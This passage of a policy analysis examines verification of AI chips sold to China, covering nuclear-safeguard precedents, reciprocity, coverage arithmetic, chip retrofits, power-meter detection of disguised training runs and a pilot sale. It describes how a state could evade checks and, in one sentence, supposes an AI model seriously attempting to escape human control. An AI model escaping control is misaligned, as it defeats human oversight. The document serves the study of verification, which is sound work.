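How long one-sided checks can last depends on what they require. Location reports are a small burden for a commercial buyer and don't restrict its work, so a supply of good chips could be enough to get buyers to accept them. Limits on training or military use would constrain the Chinese state, and it may not accept them in exchange for chips, especially as Huawei's products improve and the imported chips become less valuable to it.

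Washington could also offer Beijing evidence about American data centres, instead of chips, in return for evidence about Chinese ones. This would suit opponents of chip sales such as Amodei. It could also give Washington evidence about Huawei chips and smuggled chips in China, which location checks on H200s cannot provide.

### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspections are the best-known example of unequal verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have no such duty. The treaty promises the other members access to civilian nuclear technology, much as a chip seller would offer chips in exchange for verification.

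Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so unequal inspections can last more than half a century. But the non-nuclear states received more than technology. Their neighbours accepted the same inspections, so Japan, for example, gained evidence about South Korea. Many non-nuclear states also relied on American military protection. The inspectors worked for an international agency, not the country selling the reactors. A chips-for-verification trade would give China none of these benefits.

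Before the treaty was signed, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while their American and British competitors were exempt. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary inspection agreements. China's took effect in 1989. The IAEA chooses which eligible sites to inspect and inspects only a few.

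These visits reveal nothing about American warheads, but they answered a complaint about unequal treatment. A similar offer for chips could do the same. If Washington required location checks at some American commercial data centres and shared the results, Chinese officials would find it harder to call the arrangement one-way, and Beijing would still learn nothing about the Pentagon's AI work.

China does not fit the role of a non-nuclear state well. It already has leading AI labs, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it belongs to the privileged group that chooses which of its sites to open to inspection. India, which never joined the treaty and calls it discriminatory, still obtained nuclear fuel while opening only the reactors it had selected.

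Washington and Moscow inspected each other when they limited their own arsenals. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each visited the other's missile bases and stationed inspectors outside a factory on the other's territory. The nuclear precedents therefore support one-sided checks on a civilian purchase, but suggest mutual checks if the terms limit what a rival power may build.

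The IAEA's example does not support a remote off-switch. As Ansari points out, the agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot disable their nuclear facilities from a distance.

### What reciprocity would cost the United States

American AI labs would lose the most from leaks because they have the most advanced models. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and a tap that copies traffic between chips would be an obvious target for spies. Aarne and Petrie say that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. If China obtained an American model that way, it would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

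Washington would probably exclude military and intelligence sites, as it did from nuclear inspections. Beijing could then suspect Washington of moving ordinary work onto the inspected chips to free other chips for the Pentagon. Washington has the same problem with China's unverified chips.

Reciprocity would also limit what the United States could do. Under a one-sided trade, BIS can change the terms and American labs can train whatever they like. Mutual limits on training might restrict the United States more than China, because it has far more chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says Washington should avoid squandering the American lead in computing power. Declarations alone would not reduce that lead, but they would show Beijing how large it is.

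Private companies own most of the data centres, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to admit inspectors. The United States already lets international inspectors into private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the 1998 law that put the treaty into effect allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exception for data centres would make the new law easier to pass but less valuable to China.

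### Has anyone offered it?

As of early December 2026, no US official, AI laboratory or lawmaker appears to have offered to let China check American AI chips. The two governments have started to talk about AI safety, but they have kept chips out of at least part of those talks.

China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 Beijing summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent said the United States wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk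 notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and further talks later that month (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). With an alert system, each government decides what to report about itself. In November the two leaders also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

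More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked for the tools that reciprocal verification would need. In a July statement quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged Washington to support "an international effort" to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress has since recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither the statement nor the recommendation includes opening American data centres to Chinese inspectors.

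Anthropic has come closest to opening an American lab to outsiders. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. These evaluators could in principle supply evidence to another government, but Amodei has not proposed this and treats coordination with China as a separate step with serious verification problems. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the labs, rather than governments, to agree on a pace of development that third parties can verify.

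On November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers from both countries, set out ways to turn AI safety commitments into claims that each country could check. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also discusses how the two could develop verification technology jointly. They write that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

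## Verified chips already installed as a basis for a treaty

Washington might sell verified chips to China to prepare for a possible treaty. If the two countries later agreed to limit dangerous AI development, some Chinese data centres would already contain chips that an outsider could check, so nobody would have to wait years for new hardware.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* how export controls could lead to a treaty. They expect companies to demand chips that protect AI models from theft, and governments to require the same features in foreign data centres that receive controlled chips. Engineers would fix flaws found in use. Then some alarming event, such as an AI model's serious attempt to escape human control, might persuade the major powers to extend the existing system to the leading labs, review its design together,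 and rely on it as a stopgap while they built a better one.

The early users of on-chip verification features are data centres in partly restricted countries, not in China. To apply the argument to China, Washington would have to assume that the features could perform new tasks, since a treaty would require different checks from an export licence. The chips would also have to be in service at the time of the treaty and make up enough of China's computing power to matter, and both governments would have to trust them.

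Other researchers support the general idea. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement would bring immediate benefits while letting governments test methods for later AI agreements. Aarne and Petrie expect checks on exported chips to be among the earliest uses of on-chip verification hardware. Ansari recommends three stages, each building on the last: domestic regulation, enforcement between two states, and a multilateral treaty.

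But officials could learn much of this without selling anything to China. Only one of Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods uses the chip itself, and officials could try it in Malaysia. A sale to China would also test verification against a state with a strong reason to cheat, and would put chips where a treaty would need them.

### Giving old chips new tasks

A location check does not measure how much training a chip has done. Ansari lists location tracking among the tools for enforcement between two states, but relies mainly on metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, and physical inspection for treaty verification.

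A firmware update could add some verification functions to installed chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs and the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to make a meter, but also the weakest against a cheating owner, because the counters were designed for finding faults and firmware can access them. Under another proposal, the firmware would save snapshots of a model's weights during training and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each. Inspectors could later rerun part of the training and compare the results, although nobody has yet proved such a scheme secure.

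The flexHEG, the second processor that Aarne and Petrie describe, handles new tasks much better. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if the owner did not install one. Treaty rules would then reach every chip within a few months. But whoever signed the updates could stop the chips by withholding them, as with an operating licence. The seller has no such power over an H200 with ordinary firmware, and its owner could refuse the update.

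### How much of the rival's computing power is covered

Suppose a rival starts with 1 million unverified chips. Each year it adds 400,000 more unverified chips and buys 400,000 verified ones of the same speed.

| Time | Unverified chips | Verified chips | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 million | 0 | 0 percent |
| After 1 year | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 22 percent |
| After 2 years | 1.8 million | 0.8 million | 31 percent |
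| After 3 years | 2.2 million | 1.2 million | 35 percent |
| After 10 years | 5.0 million | 4.0 million | 44 percent |

The share can never reach 50 percent, because half of the new chips are unverified. The percentage is also misleading, because the sale raises it only by adding verified chips. The rival would have 2.2 million unverified chips after three years with or without the sale. The sale would reduce that number only if it led the rival to buy fewer unverified chips, which is unlikely while Huawei sells everything it can make.

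Enforcing a limit on large training runs depends on how many chips are unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in proposed treaties, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per training run. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, it would complete about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ operations in that time would take about 260,000 chips. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for all but 260,000 of the rival's 3.4 million chips.

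| Limit on one training run | H200s needed to reach it in 90 days | Coverage needed with 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 260 | 99.99 percent |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,600 | 99.9 percent |
| 10²⁷ operations | 260,000 | 92 percent |

A rival willing to wait could cheat with fewer chips by running them for longer, which would push the required coverage even higher. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several groups of about 5,000 chips in separate buildings carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. They want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. At 35 percent coverage, a rival using every unverified chip would take only about 1.5 times as long as it would with all its chips. A hundredfold delay would require 99 percent coverage.

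Inspections and other methods can count toward these percentages, so a treaty does not need special features in every chip, but the methods together have to cover everything. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating government will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent checks on 1.2 million chips would do little to deter a government that had another 2.2 million unmonitored.

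In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement could hold if the parties detected violations early enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75 percent, put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10 percent or more, and thought winning was at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is then worth at most 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, about the same as the value of 1 for keeping the agreement. With two-thirds of a rival's chips unwatched, the other side could hardly count on detecting a violation that early.

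Some agreements would need far less coverage. A lab might only want to show that it had tested a new model for dangerous abilities, and it could run those tests on a few verified chips. If very few verified chips were available, Aarne and Petrie would use them this way, because the tests would provide much of the reassurance at a fraction of the cost. If a lab trained its public models on verified chips, outsiders could also match each one to a recorded training run, but they would learn nothing about models that the lab had trained elsewhere and kept private.

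China has no verified chips, because the few H200s that reached it came without verification terms. Even if the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia's autumn sales would have paid for had carried verification features, they would have made up only about 3 percent of China's computing power. That total includes the 1.8 million unverified H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate and Huawei's expected output for 2026. All 580,000 H200s that BIS approved would have made up about 18 percent.

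### How long the chips last

The example assumes that no chip ever wears out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that 30 percent of computing capacity is lost each year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average between 2012 and 2019. That rate is probably too high for modern chips. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025), a study of AI's environmental cost, treats five years as a typical life for data-centre equipment. Avellar and Grunewald put physical replacements of A100s and H100s at only 0.45 percent a year, so owners mostly retire chips because better ones are available.

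Suppose the rival retires a fixed share of its old chips each year before adding the new ones.

| Retired each year | Verified share after three years | Unverified chips left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 percent | 2.2 million |
| 20 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 million |
| 30 percent | 42 percent | 1.2 million |

Chip ageing helps a little, because the rival's first million chips were all unverified and go out of use first. But even at the fastest rate of ageing, the rival keeps more than four times the 260,000 unverified chips it would need to break the loosest limit. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they will probably run old ones for as long as they can.

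Verified coverage would shrink once sales stopped, as older chips were retired. If the verified sales ended after three years, with 20 percent of chips retiring annually and unverified purchases continuing, coverage would fall from 40 percent to 22 percent over the next three years. Washington therefore could not rely on one large batch to stay useful until a treaty was signed. The H200 came out in 2024, so a batch sold in 2027 would also provide a shrinking share of China's computing power as faster chips appeared.

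A chip can also stop reporting while it still works. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analysed two and a half years of errors on an American supercomputer, found that the GPU System Processor was the chips' most vulnerable hardware component. Petrie and colleagues want Nvidia to publish the design of this small processor, which manages the rest of the chip, so that engineers could adapt it for verification. If a treaty relied on this processor for reporting, it would need a way to tell a fault from an evasion.

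### Retrofitting the rest

Adding verification to chips already in service could raise coverage much faster than selling new ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need one to two years to develop a flexHEG that sits alongside an existing chip, and another year to mass-produce and install it. A new AI chip with adequate security would take at least two years to develop, and such chips would need more than another year to make up most of the stock.

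In the example, inspectors would have to retrofit 1.94 million of the 2.2 million unverified chips to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations. If the 1.2 million imported chips had also lacked verification features, inspectors would have to retrofit 3.14 million. Building the features in before the sale saves 38 percent of that work. But a treaty that gives inspectors access to nearly 2 million chips could also give them access to the imported ones. And if the seller had sold nothing, inspectors would still have only 1.94 million chips to retrofit.

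The hard part is finding the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and government registries, followed by a recall of some older chips. They think the census could easily reach very high coverage because a few multinational companies own most AI chips and already keep records for export controls. This is much less true in China, where Huawei makes many of the chips and smugglers brought in others. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the top of that range could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in under eight months with its chips running at half their peak speed.

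Equipment outside the chip can monitor its use without altering it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), researchers used a power meter to look for training disguised as the everyday running of a finished model. Training repeats a cycle that makes the chips' power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Even when the researchers tried to hide this rhythm, their test caught most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven. It also needed 93 percent more computing power to reach the same result, which would raise the number of chips in the example from 260,000 to about 500,000.

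This is better evidence than Scher and Thiergart had in 2024, when they expected that it would be difficult to classify computing work from power readings if a state was determined to disguise it. The meter should work on chips from any maker, including Huawei. But somebody has to install it, so it cannot detect training in a building that inspectors do not know about.

### Trust in a feature built for export controls

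If the United States first uses a chip feature to enforce its export controls, the feature could be harder to share later under a treaty. In 2025, China summoned Nvidia partly because of American calls for tracking in exported chips. A Chinese negotiator who saw the same tracking code in a draft treaty might conclude that Washington was using the treaty to extend its export controls. Petrie and colleagues accept that an early system would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have watched the chips being made.

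The two governments could at least change who controls the feature. Chips with secure boot normally run only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to cancel that key and let a body chosen by both sides approve firmware instead. China would then have to trust that Nvidia had kept no other way into the chips, which is the same problem that a joint design is meant to solve.

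If BIS had received location reports for three years and used them only as the licence allowed, Chinese officials would have some reason to accept the next step. But if it had used a few missed reports as a pretext to stop sales, the feature would have made a treaty harder to reach. Whether the one-sided period helps therefore depends on how Washington behaves, and its record on chip supply gives Beijing little reason to expect restraint.

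### What a small pilot could teach

A pilot sale would avoid most of these difficulties, because it would not try to cover China's computing power. A thousand H200s would cost about $30 million and add less than 0.1 percent to China's existing chips. ByteDance or another commercial buyer could run them at one site, and both governments would receive the same reports.

The parties would learn from the installed chips how often chips fail to report when nobody is cheating. If 1,000 chips each reported once a day, the parties would expect 365,000 reports a year. If one report in a thousand went missing because of a cable fault or a failed processor, somebody would have to explain 365 gaps. An agreement covering a million chips would produce a thousand times as many gaps, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones matter and how long the two sides take to settle them.

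The pilot could also include confidential safety tests, which a treaty might need. The UK AI Security Institute has already run such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software group, according to Baker and colleagues. The tests used confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program that all parties have approved and keeps each party's data hidden from the others. A Chinese lab could supply a model and American testers could supply secret questions, and both would see only the result. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's confidential computing for the H100 did not yet work across several chips at once, so the first tests might have to use small models.

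Independent researchers could try to break some of the chips, which is the kind of hostile testing Baker and colleagues want before any government relies on the technology. A pilot would provide less evidence of what the Chinese state could do, because an intelligence agency that found a serious flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until a treaty made it valuable.

The most useful addition might be a cluster of Huawei chips at the same site, fitted with power meters and running work both sides agreed on. A treaty would have to cover Huawei chips, but no American sale can put verification features in them.
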